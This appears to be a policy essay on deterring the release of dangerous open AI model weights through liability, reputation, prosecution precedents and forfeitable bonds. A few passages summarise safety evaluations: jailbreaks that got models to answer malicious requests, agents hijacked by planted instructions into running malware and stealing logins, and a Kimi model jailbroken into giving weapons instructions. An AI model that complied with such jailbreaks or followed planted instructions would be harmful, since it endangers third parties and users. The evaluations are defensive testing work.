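A developer can make the problem worse by publishing through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, but they seldom do so just because the subsidiary cannot.

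Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. In his example, a developer with $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds what each choice would cost under strict liability if victims could prove every case.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damages | Total |
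|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because its total cost, including damages, is the lowest at $60 million. If negligence law required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because it would then spend only $50 million and owe no damages.

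But the comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, and a negligence rule would not get the developer to adopt it. If courts required that programme, the developer would save money by sticking with the basic one and risking a lawsuit. If victims could prove only a quarter of cases, as may well happen with open weights, the basic programme would cost the developer $22.5 million in all, and the developer would choose it even if courts required the advanced one.

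### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two main faults in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Nobody could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no working court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident it can pay for, the damages should also cover the risk of such a catastrophe.

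In its simplest form, the extra award would be

(chance of catastrophe × its harm) ÷ chance of a smaller accident

Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion in harm and a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million. If a court would award $200 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive payment would also be $10 million. The developer would then have a reason to consider the catastrophe before releasing the model, even though no court could make it pay for one.

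The award is only as reliable as the estimate of the catastrophe. If an expert witness put the chance at one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the same formula would give $20 billion. A jury would have to choose between such figures without having seen the event. Even someone who takes the risk very seriously could doubt that a jury can measure it, though Weil says most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses catastrophic risks or that his proposals are politically viable.

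A developer with $2 billion could not pay a $20 billion award, so an award that large would also bring back the judgment-proof problem. Weil would address this by combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to an advertisement for a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026).

The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's $200 million award would be 20 times as large.

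Weil acknowledges that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data might meet that condition, but blocking a popular scam probably would not.

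Small developers could suffer most from broader liability. Nobel and colleagues warn that a lawsuit that is routine for a large corporation could destroy a community project with little money and no insurance, even if the project won. De Gregorio adds that a broad duty to prevent misuse favours closed models, because open developers cannot see or control what users do. An exemption for small projects would reduce the burden, but a small group can publish a dangerous model, especially by altering someone else's.

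A Chinese developer may have little to fear from an American damages award. An American court needs jurisdiction over the company, and posting a file that anyone can download may not be enough to establish it. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments since 2017, but their guidelines allow them to refuse any part of an award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, which would include most of the punitive damages Weil proposes. Damages would be easier to collect from Moonshot if it completed the revenue-sharing deals it has discussed with American cloud companies, because a court could order those companies to pay victims from the money they owed Moonshot.

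## Damage to reputation

Unlike a patient who sues over a released model, customers who stop trusting the developer can leave without proving a case. This requires no new law or judgment, and the losses can start within days, even in countries where American and European courts have little power. Lost trust deters a developer only if the developer needs the people who disapprove of the release.

### Whose opinion costs money

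Customers can put the most pressure on a developer that sells access to its models, since a bank that pays for Moonshot's API can switch to another company's. Open weights weaken this pressure because many users pay nothing, so Moonshot loses no revenue when someone deletes a free copy of K3 in protest.

Investors mainly care about lost trust when it threatens future profits. They have more influence over a start-up that needs new money every few months than over DeepSeek, which its founder firmly controls.

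AI companies can find it hard to ignore objections from their staff, because experienced researchers are scarce. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Staff who thought a model too dangerous to publish could put similar pressure on their employer. But many researchers want the public to be able to use their work, so they might be more likely to protest if the company kept a model private.

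Other developers are unlikely to shun a company just for publishing weights, since many of them signed the July letter defending the practice. Governments that distrust a company can impose formal bans, and they also influence the other audiences by testing models and publishing the results.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

A company that cheats its customers loses their repeat business, so it bears some of the cost of its misconduct. This often doesn't happen when the victims aren't its customers. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they don't buy from the company, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Its customers could, but they have little reason to because the dumping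 doesn't make the plating worse.

Misuse of a released model usually harms people who aren't the developer's customers, and it doesn't make the model worse for other users. The patient hurt in an attack that used K3 was probably never a Moonshot customer, and K3 works as well as before for a programmer who uses it to build websites.

Some customers may still leave. Lott and colleagues mention arguments that evidence of pollution can make customers doubt a company's products, and that customers and employees may care about the environment for its own sake. A hospital might similarly suspect that a developer careless about misuse of its models is also careless about patients' data.

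Some safety flaws hurt customers directly, while others, such as weakness to jailbreaks, mostly endanger other people. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models that covered both. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the same model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider, and in simulations the hijacked agents ran malware and stole users' login details. A company choosing a model for its own office has much more reason to worry about hijacking than about jailbreaks.

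### Evidence from polluters and banks

Economists estimate reputational losses from the change in a company's share price when news of misconduct breaks. They first work out how the shares would normally have moved, given what the whole market did that day. Any further drop is the loss investors expect from the news. Subtracting fines and other legal costs leaves an estimate of the damage to reputation.

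Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that broke environmental laws. According to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% after a first report of allegations and 1.58% after formal charges.

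Legal costs were large enough to explain those losses without any damage to reputation. In the cases with data on penalties, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while share value fell by an average of 0.62%. Without the cases that first reached the press at settlement, reputation accounts for about a fifth of the loss, but that fraction could easily be due to chance. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages also lost more share value, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

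The study's data end before social media and before many investors paid attention to companies' environmental records. However, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with more recent data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. By contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that when companies had misled investors about their accounts, the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

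Pollution and false accounts differ in many ways besides who gets hurt. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, made a closer comparison by studying companies, most of them financial firms, that UK regulators had penalised for breaking financial rules. At the time, the regulators normally announced a case only after they had finished it and set the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases from 2001 to 2011 and dropped those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked early, or coincided with other news about the company, which left 40.

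In 26 of these cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had wronged outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering.

| Average, as % of company's value | Wronged customers or investors | Wronged outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
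| Fines and compensation | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Change left over, attributed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Neither gain in the last column is statistically significant, so investors probably reacted little when the victims were outsiders. But with only 14 cases, the study could have missed a real loss of 1% or even 2%. The difference between the two groups is significant, and fines can't explain that difference because they were slightly larger for wrongs against outsiders.

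Armour and colleagues conclude in a VoxEU column that legal penalties should be much larger when the victims are third parties. The same reasoning suggests that a government worried about misuse of released weights can't leave punishment to the market.

Moonshot was worth $50 billion in October, so a 2.31% loss would be nearly $1.2 billion. A certain loss of that size would outweigh the gain from publishing K3 if publishing accounted for 1% of the rise in Moonshot's valuation, but not if it accounted for 10%. The loss might be close to zero if investors treated misuse of K3 as a wrong to outsiders.

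### Companies without a share price

These studies cover only publicly traded companies. Z.ai and MiniMax were publicly traded by the summer of 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), but Moonshot and DeepSeek were still private. A private company's valuation changes only when it raises money, and by then too much else has happened to isolate the effect of one bad report.

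Even a share price would not reflect everything that matters to a state-backed developer, because a government that wants its country's models to spread may support a company that has lost the trust of foreign customers. The studies also concern companies accused, usually by a regulator, of breaking a rule, while publishing weights is legal nearly everywhere. Investors might react less to a legal release that turned out badly, because there would be no official finding of fault.

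### After the official evaluations

The evaluations of Chinese models offer more direct evidence, but it is limited. DeepSeek does not seem to have suffered much from CAISI's report. By June 2026, eight months after the report, it was seeking a valuation of $59 billion, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). DeepSeek had not taken outside money before, so there is no earlier valuation to compare.

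Chinese developers as a group also kept gaining users. In April 2026 their models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Chinese open models had peaked at nearly 30% the year before. But DeepSeek might have lost users to other Chinese developers, and some cautious companies may have left without affecting the total.

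CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth came before the evaluation, so it doesn't show how users responded. CAISI found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. CAISI published its evaluation of K2 Thinking after that month, so this figure doesn't show users' response either, and the evaluation's findings did not cover safeguards against misuse.

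Z.ai should be easier to study because its shares trade every day. On 17 July 2026, CAISI (2026) published a mixed assessment of GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did, but it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. Moonshot had announced a competing model, K3, the day before, so a fall in Z.ai's shares that week could have been a reaction to K3. Armour and colleagues would probably have excluded the case for that reason.

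The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model's weights. It found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack.

Moonshot then raised $3.5 billion, well above its original target of $1 billion to $2 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. That appears to be the $31.5 billion valuation Dina had reported the day before the assessment, plus the new money, so investors don't seem to have demanded a lower price. But they had probably agreed on the price before they could read the results. The October round at about $50 billion is a somewhat better test, because investors had by then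 had months to consider the findings. Customers were not deterred either. More than 70% of Moonshot's new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

The reaction may have been weak partly because tests of dangerous abilities also measure useful ones. Security companies could read in the K3 assessment that the model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any earlier open model. Readers may also have doubted the testers' motives. CAISI's DeepSeek announcement quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, celebrating American dominance and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A customer in Brazil could reasonably read that as a sales pitch, even if the tests were sound.

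Test results also have less effect when they are published late. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months. By September, when CAISI published its findings on R1 and two later models, many companies had already built products on them.

Moonshot seems to have felt little pressure to answer its critics. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week jailbreaking an earlier Kimi model until it gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard said it told Moonshot but got no reply, and Moonshot did not respond to CBS News either.

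### Releases delayed for safety

OpenAI has twice delayed publishing weights, citing safety. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

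The second delay was much shorter. On 11 July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's new open-weight models for more safety tests, noting that it could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models on 5 August. It also published the results of an experiment in which its staff trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The staff concluded that the retrained model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

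OpenAI had good reason to protect its reputation, because it sells closed models to large companies that care about safety. But it may also have waited because Moonshot published its strong K2 model the same week, and OpenAI did not want its first open release in years to look weak in comparison.

The delay did little visible harm to the models' popularity. CAISI's comparison with K2 Thinking implies that they had more than twice as many downloads in their first month as R1 had. The delay lasted only a few weeks, so the case doesn't show that concern for reputation could make a company give up a release altogether. Meta went further in June 2023 when it withheld Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording, because of the risk of misuse. However, none of Meta's business depended on publishing Voicebox.

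If a developer holds back a model's weights, someone else may publish them anyway. In October 2022 Stability AI was delaying version 1.5 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly because regulators and members of the public had raised concerns about misuse. Runway, which had helped develop the model, put the weights on Hugging Face. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove them, then withdrew its request.

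### Credit among programmers

Publishing also improves developers' reputations, and their rivals notice. Moonshot began publishing its models after DeepSeek attracted attention for its open releases, according to Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding*. Praise from programmers can bring in users and investment, and it may help a company hire researchers who want others to build on their work.

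The same release can improve a developer's standing with programmers and damage it with a government. Which opinion matters more depends on where the developer gets its money and staff. OpenAI and Google need the trust of large companies and of officials in Washington, so a release that ends in scandal could do them a lot of harm. An obscure start-up has little trust to lose, and even a critical government report may bring it useful publicity.

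Some users prefer weaker safeguards. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data much more strictly than before. Many users complained, partly because the new version was also worse at drawing people. Stability loosened the filter in version 2.1, released less than two weeks later.

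## Punishing other publications that could not be withdrawn

No government appears to have punished an AI developer for publishing weights. But governments have threatened or prosecuted people who released other things that nobody could take back, including an encryption program, plans for a printable gun, a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments, and a paper on bird flu. In most of these cases the threat came after the release, so it could affect only what the publishers did next.

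### A free encryption program

In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages and files. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read encrypted messages. ChinaTalk suggests that China's draft export rules might speed up the release of AI models in the same way. Zimmermann gave PGP to friends, and somebody posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that people abroad could also read.

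American law treated strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. Federal investigators opened a case against Zimmermann in 1993, long after his encryption program, PGP, had spread. The maximum sentence was 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in The Independent. His lawyer said Zimmermann had never intentionally exported PGP and had given it away as "a political statement", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

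Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. By then PGP was available worldwide. Volunteers outside the US had released an improved version in 1992, and in 1995 MIT Press had printed the source code as a book. Phreak FM (2026), a technology blog, notes that anyone abroad could scan the pages and have a working program within hours. This method would not work for K3, which would fill about 520 million pages at 3,000 bytes a page.

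The prosecutor, William Keane, said, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," according to press reports quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996). The technology writer Simson Garfinkel thought the government wanted to keep everyone scared while avoiding the bad publicity of a trial, according to the reposted news report *AP story on PGP* (Anonymous, 1996).

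Export law did restrain some other people. Netscape gave most foreign customers a version of its web browser with weaker encryption. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program instead of posting it without a licence. But both were responding to the law in general, and it is hard to tell whether the investigation of Zimmermann influenced either of them. Zimmermann's career survived the investigation. He founded a company to sell PGP, and Network Associates bought the company in the late 1990s (Fisher, 2003, *A New Era for PGP*).

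### Files for a printable gun

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. The State Department wrote to Wilson three days later, demanding that he take them down, according to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*. People had downloaded them more than 100,000 times in the first two days.

The department had not decided whether Wilson had broken the law. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the department's letter said only that his group "may have released" controlled information without permission and should submit the files for review. Each violation carried a penalty of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

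Wilson removed the files from his site, though he said that removing them from public access altogether "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. Copies soon appeared on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site outside the US. More than 2,000 computers were offering the complete file there when Prindle wrote about it for Digital Trends.

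Wilson lost little by taking down the Liberator files, because anyone who wanted them could get them elsewhere. Defense Distributed also held back newer designs while it asked officials to approve them, which is better evidence that the threat worked. In 2015 it sued the government on free-speech grounds, but the courts refused to suspend the rule while the case continued.

The Trump administration settled with Defense Distributed in 2018 and agreed to let it publish its gun files. The group put them back online on 27 July, and four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. The group then started selling the files to American customers by post, because the order concerned online publication. In 2021 an appeals court let the government move the files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce rules still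 require a licence to post files online if a machine can use them directly to make certain gun parts.

Other designers carried on. In 2020, someone in Germany using the name JStark1809 published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without buying any regulated parts. American export law was little threat to him, and he hid his identity from the German police.

### A cryptocurrency mixer nobody could switch off

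Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency payments. Users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes it hard for outsiders to link the deposit to the withdrawal. It runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, a public network of computers, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop those programs.

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list on 8 August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had helped launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

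The programs kept running, but far fewer people used them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the sanctions, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
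| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

The number of new addresses using Tornado Cash also fell and stayed low. Its token, which lets holders vote on how the project is run, lost about 60% of its value within days.

Brownworth and colleagues suggest that use probably fell because Tornado Cash's main websites went offline and some large cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to it. People could still use the programs directly, but that takes more skill. A ban on commercial hosts could reduce the use of K3 in a similar way.

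The sanctions were very likely the main cause of the decline, because it was so sudden. They probably did not cause all of it, since cryptocurrency prices had crashed earlier in 2022 after a boom, and some users would have left anyway.

The people who stayed could still hide their payments. After many users withdrew their money, deposits slowly built up again, and in all but the largest pool they rose above their earlier level. The recovery matters because a mixer works better when it holds more people's money. A published AI model does not depend on other users, so driving most of them away would not weaken it for the rest.

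Brownworth and colleagues also studied the businesses that assemble Ethereum transactions into batches, called blocks, for the network to record. The share of blocks that included Tornado Cash payments generally rose after the sanctions. After a federal court upheld the Treasury's decision in August 2023, some large block builders began leaving these payments out. Two builders produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. Such blocks tended to pay lower fees, so the researchers conclude that the builders who kept including the payments were acting on principle.

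In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash programs, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the court rejected the lower court's comparison of the programs to a vending machine, because a vending machine has an owner, while nobody could control or remove these programs. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A company that publishes weights would have a harder time using this argument, because it has bank accounts and other property that the Treasury can clearly freeze.

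### The Tornado Cash developers

Prosecutors also charged the three founders. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in Amsterdam, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court convicted him of money laundering, sentenced him to 64 months in prison and confiscated €1.9 million in cryptocurrency and a Porsche. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left prison under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

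The US arrested Roman Storm, a naturalised American, in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). He faces up to five years in prison for the conviction and up to 40 on the other two charges. A retrial on the undecided charges is due to begin on 26 April 2027, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*. As of August 2026, the judge had not decided whether to overturn the conviction. The US also charged the third founder, Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen, but does not appear to have arrested him.

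When the judge asked whether just creating Tornado Cash was illegal, one of Storm's prosecutors said no, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The prosecutors argue that he also maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. A Justice Department official had said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. A developer could draw the awkward lesson that it is safer to publish a dangerous tool and abandon it than to stay involved with it.

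The sanctions and prosecutions affected other people too. GitHub removed Tornado Cash's source code, then restored it after the Treasury explained in September 2022 that Americans could lawfully publish and study it. In April 2024 the US arrested the founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer, and within weeks the company behind its rival Wasabi announced that it would stop its mixing service. In 2025 another group launched Privacy Pools, a mixer that lets users show that their money does not come from known criminal deposits. As with Tencent's weaker cyber model, the developers still published, but in a form less likely to cause legal trouble.

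### A licence for a bird-flu paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. As few as five mutations could be enough to allow this, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Fouchier described the work in general terms in September 2011 and wanted to publish the details in the journal *Science*. Critics feared that terrorists could use the details.

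The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed an export licence. Officials saw the licence requirement as the only tool they had, according to slides from a 2015 meeting published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. European export rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption covered his paper.

In April 2012 Fouchier told reporters, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript," according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. If he had published without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. He soon applied under protest. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he had the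 licence by 27 April. *Science* published the paper in June.

Fouchier backed down and applied for approval before the details were public, which makes his case the closest to that of a developer that has announced a model but not yet published its weights. But he gave up very little by applying, because the government approved the paper. If it had refused, he would have had to abandon publication or risk prison, and his public defiance is not reliable evidence of which he would have chosen.

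Erasmus challenged the licence requirement, but a district court sided with the government in September 2013, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need licences. An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence and there was nothing left to decide. It is unclear whether the rule discouraged other Dutch scientists. Leading flu researchers around the world paused this kind of work for a year from January 2012, but they were responding to the wider public alarm.

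### When publishers obeyed

Four selected cases cannot show how often such threats work. All of them became well known because somebody published or insisted on publishing, so they leave out anyone who quietly gave up. Most of the publishers were individuals or small groups, and none had spent anything close to the cost of a leading AI model. A company that has spent $100 million on training has more to recover by publishing, but it also depends on investors and suppliers that a government can pressure. Few companies could train K3, whereas many programmers could have written something like PGP, so stopping one company would achieve more, at least until a rival caught up.

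None of the publishers faced a clear ban on exactly what they planned to do. Zimmermann could argue that he had exported nothing, the State Department was unsure about Wilson's files, and the Treasury had never before sanctioned a program that nobody controlled. Fouchier could cite the exemption for basic research. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a determined developer would respond to a clear rule. The best evidence comes from the Ethereum block builders, some of which began to cooperate only after a court had upheld the sanctions, but they had much less at stake than the people who created Tornado Cash.

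It also mattered whether the government could enforce its orders against the publisher. Wilson lived in Texas and Fouchier in Rotterdam, and both did what their own governments told them. People sharing Wilson's files from other countries had no such reason to stop. The US and the Netherlands arrested the two Tornado Cash founders who lived there, while the third, Semenov, apparently remained free. If the US charged Moonshot's managers, they could probably avoid arrest as Semenov has, as long as they stayed in China. But if Beijing ordered them not to publish, it could enforce the order, as the US could with Wilson.

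All these men risked prison, whereas most of the penalties available against AI developers would fall on a company. Fouchier's employer could probably have paid a fine of $102,000, so the risk of prison more plausibly explains why he changed his mind. A company facing the same fine might have published and contested the fine later.

Wilson and Fouchier both objected on principle to the direct orders they received, but they complied and went to court. When Wilson found a legal way to keep distributing his files, he used it. Liang may be just as committed to openness at DeepSeek, but he would probably also obey if Beijing told him to keep a model private, and he would have much less chance of challenging the order in court.

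## Fixing the penalty before the release

Wilson and Fouchier could not be sure what their governments would do if they published. A developer would be less uncertain if it had already handed over the money it stood to lose, which must happen before the weights are released. This arrangement is meant to address the main weaknesses of later punishment: the punisher may not act, the penalty may come years late, and the developer may have too little money to pay or keep its assets out of reach.

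The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), compared such pledges to the hostages that rulers once gave to show they would keep a treaty. A company can do something similar by handing over something valuable that it will lose if it breaks a deal. Williamson distinguished these commitments, which help two parties cooperate, from threats, which one side makes alone to get ahead of a rival. A fine for publishing weights is a threat, while a deposit that the developer agrees to lose if it publishes them is a commitment. The developer might agree to the deposit in exchange for chips that a supplier would otherwise hesitate to sell.

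A hostage should also be something the other side is less tempted to keep. Williamson wrote that a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the ugly one for this reason. Cash tempts everyone, so whoever decides that a developer has forfeited its deposit should not profit from the decision.

### A bond larger than the gain

Suppose a law lets a developer sell access to a powerful model but forbids it to publish the weights until the model has passed an independent safety test. The developer pays a deposit, called a bond, to a trustee such as a bank. If the weights become public before the model passes, a panel of testers certifies the breach and the trustee pays the deposit into a public fund. Otherwise the developer gets the deposit back on an agreed date.

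The bond multiplied by the chance of forfeiture has to be at least as large as the gain from publishing. If the developer would gain $300 million and thinks forfeiture is 90% certain, the smallest bond that deters it is

$300 million ÷ 0.9 = about $333 million

The developer can't use that money for anything else. If its investors expect an 8% annual return (its cost of capital), the bond costs it about $27 million a year. If the trustee paid 4% interest, that cost would halve.

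In the earlier example, a fine had to be nearly $1.2 billion to deter the same developer if it came three years late and had only an even chance of being imposed. The bond can be much smaller because the trustee already has the money. The developer cannot hide it, and a three-year court case does not reduce the loss, because the developer cannot use the money during the case. The remaining 10% is the chance that the panel is unwilling to take the bond or a court orders the trustee to return it.

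The bond can shrink as the model ages. If rivals caught up within a year and publishing was then worth only $60 million, a bond of $67 million would be enough. But returning the money too early would defeat the purpose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the US could prove that it would hold back on AI, notes that a government could wait until it had recovered its money from escrow and then do as it liked, and that any politically feasible sum would probably matter little beside the benefits of powerful AI. A company has less at stake than a superpower, but the sums can still be daunting. If publishing K3 was worth $1.9 billion to Moonshot, the bond would have had to be about $2.1 billion, twice the company's annual recurring revenue in October.

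Bonds for AI exist only as proposals, and none of the published ones seems to be for a bond against releasing weights. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that runs AI agents loses a bond if an authorised agent causes verified harm. The scheme destroys the bond instead of paying it to anyone, which removes the temptation Williamson worried about. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time and forfeit it if they broke a contract, but leaves the details for later.

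### What happened to mining bonds

A 1977 US law requires coal mine operators to post a bond, either money or a guarantee, that would cover regulators' cost of restoring the land if the operator doesn't. Regulators held about $10.2 billion of these bonds in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), an audit for Congress.

Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016, so regulators do collect. The money covered the restoration in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the other 26%, regulators had not yet worked out whether it was enough. Some bonds were too small because the operator had departed from its mining plan or caused water pollution that the estimate had left out. Oil and gas regulators seem to have done worse. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared the bonds required in 13 states with the cost of plugging abandoned wells,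 and found that the bonds in 11 of those states were too small to cover the average cost.

Increasing a bond later can be difficult. In 2014 Utah asked a mine operator for about $195,000 on top of its existing $445,000 bond, but the operator had filed for bankruptcy the year before and never paid. An AI developer's bond would more likely become too small because the business had grown. For instance, after Moonshot launched K3, a bond based on its earlier sales might soon have looked cheap to forfeit. The rules could make the bond rise automatically with revenue, but a developer about to publish would have little reason to pay the increase.

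The type of bond matters as well as its size. About 12% of the coal money consisted of self-bonds, in which the operator only promises to pay. *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* reports that companies in bankruptcy at one point owed $2.4 billion of the $3.86 billion then outstanding in self-bonds. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding. A National Mining Association spokesman replied that the auditors had not cited one self-bonded company that defaulted and left its land unrestored, Courthouse News reported. That is a reasonable defence of large mining companies, but an AI start-up's self-bond would be no better than a fine, because the start-up would keep the money until somebody collected it.

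Surety bonds made up another 76%. The operator pays a surety company a fee, and the surety company pays the regulator if the operator defaults. This protects the regulator well, but it may not deter an AI start-up with few assets, which could publish its weights and leave the surety company to pay. A sensible surety company would demand collateral first, which would tie up the start-up's own money.

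Mining bonds are an imperfect guide because their main purpose is to pay for repairs. Money can't undo the publication of weights, so an AI bond has to deter it by being larger than the developer's gain from publishing. That gain is much harder to estimate than the cost of replanting a mined hillside.

### Computing contracts that end automatically

Cloud companies already suspend customers that break their rules, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes suspension as one of the most practical ways to enforce rules on AI. A contract could go further by ending on the day an independent tester certifies that the customer has published a prohibited model. No developer or cloud company appears to have made such a contract public.

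The customer would lose whatever it had paid in advance. If it had paid half of a $150 million contract, it would lose $75 million, a quarter of the $300 million gain. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from the difficulty of finding other chips and the delay to the developer's next model.

After a release, the supplier would be tempted to waive the breach, because ending the contract would leave it with an empty data centre and the developer without chips. Both would be better off continuing, so even if the contract ended automatically, they could sign a new one the same day. Someone with less to gain from the deal needs the power to stop them. A government could, for example, make the termination clause a condition of the supplier's licence to buy chips.

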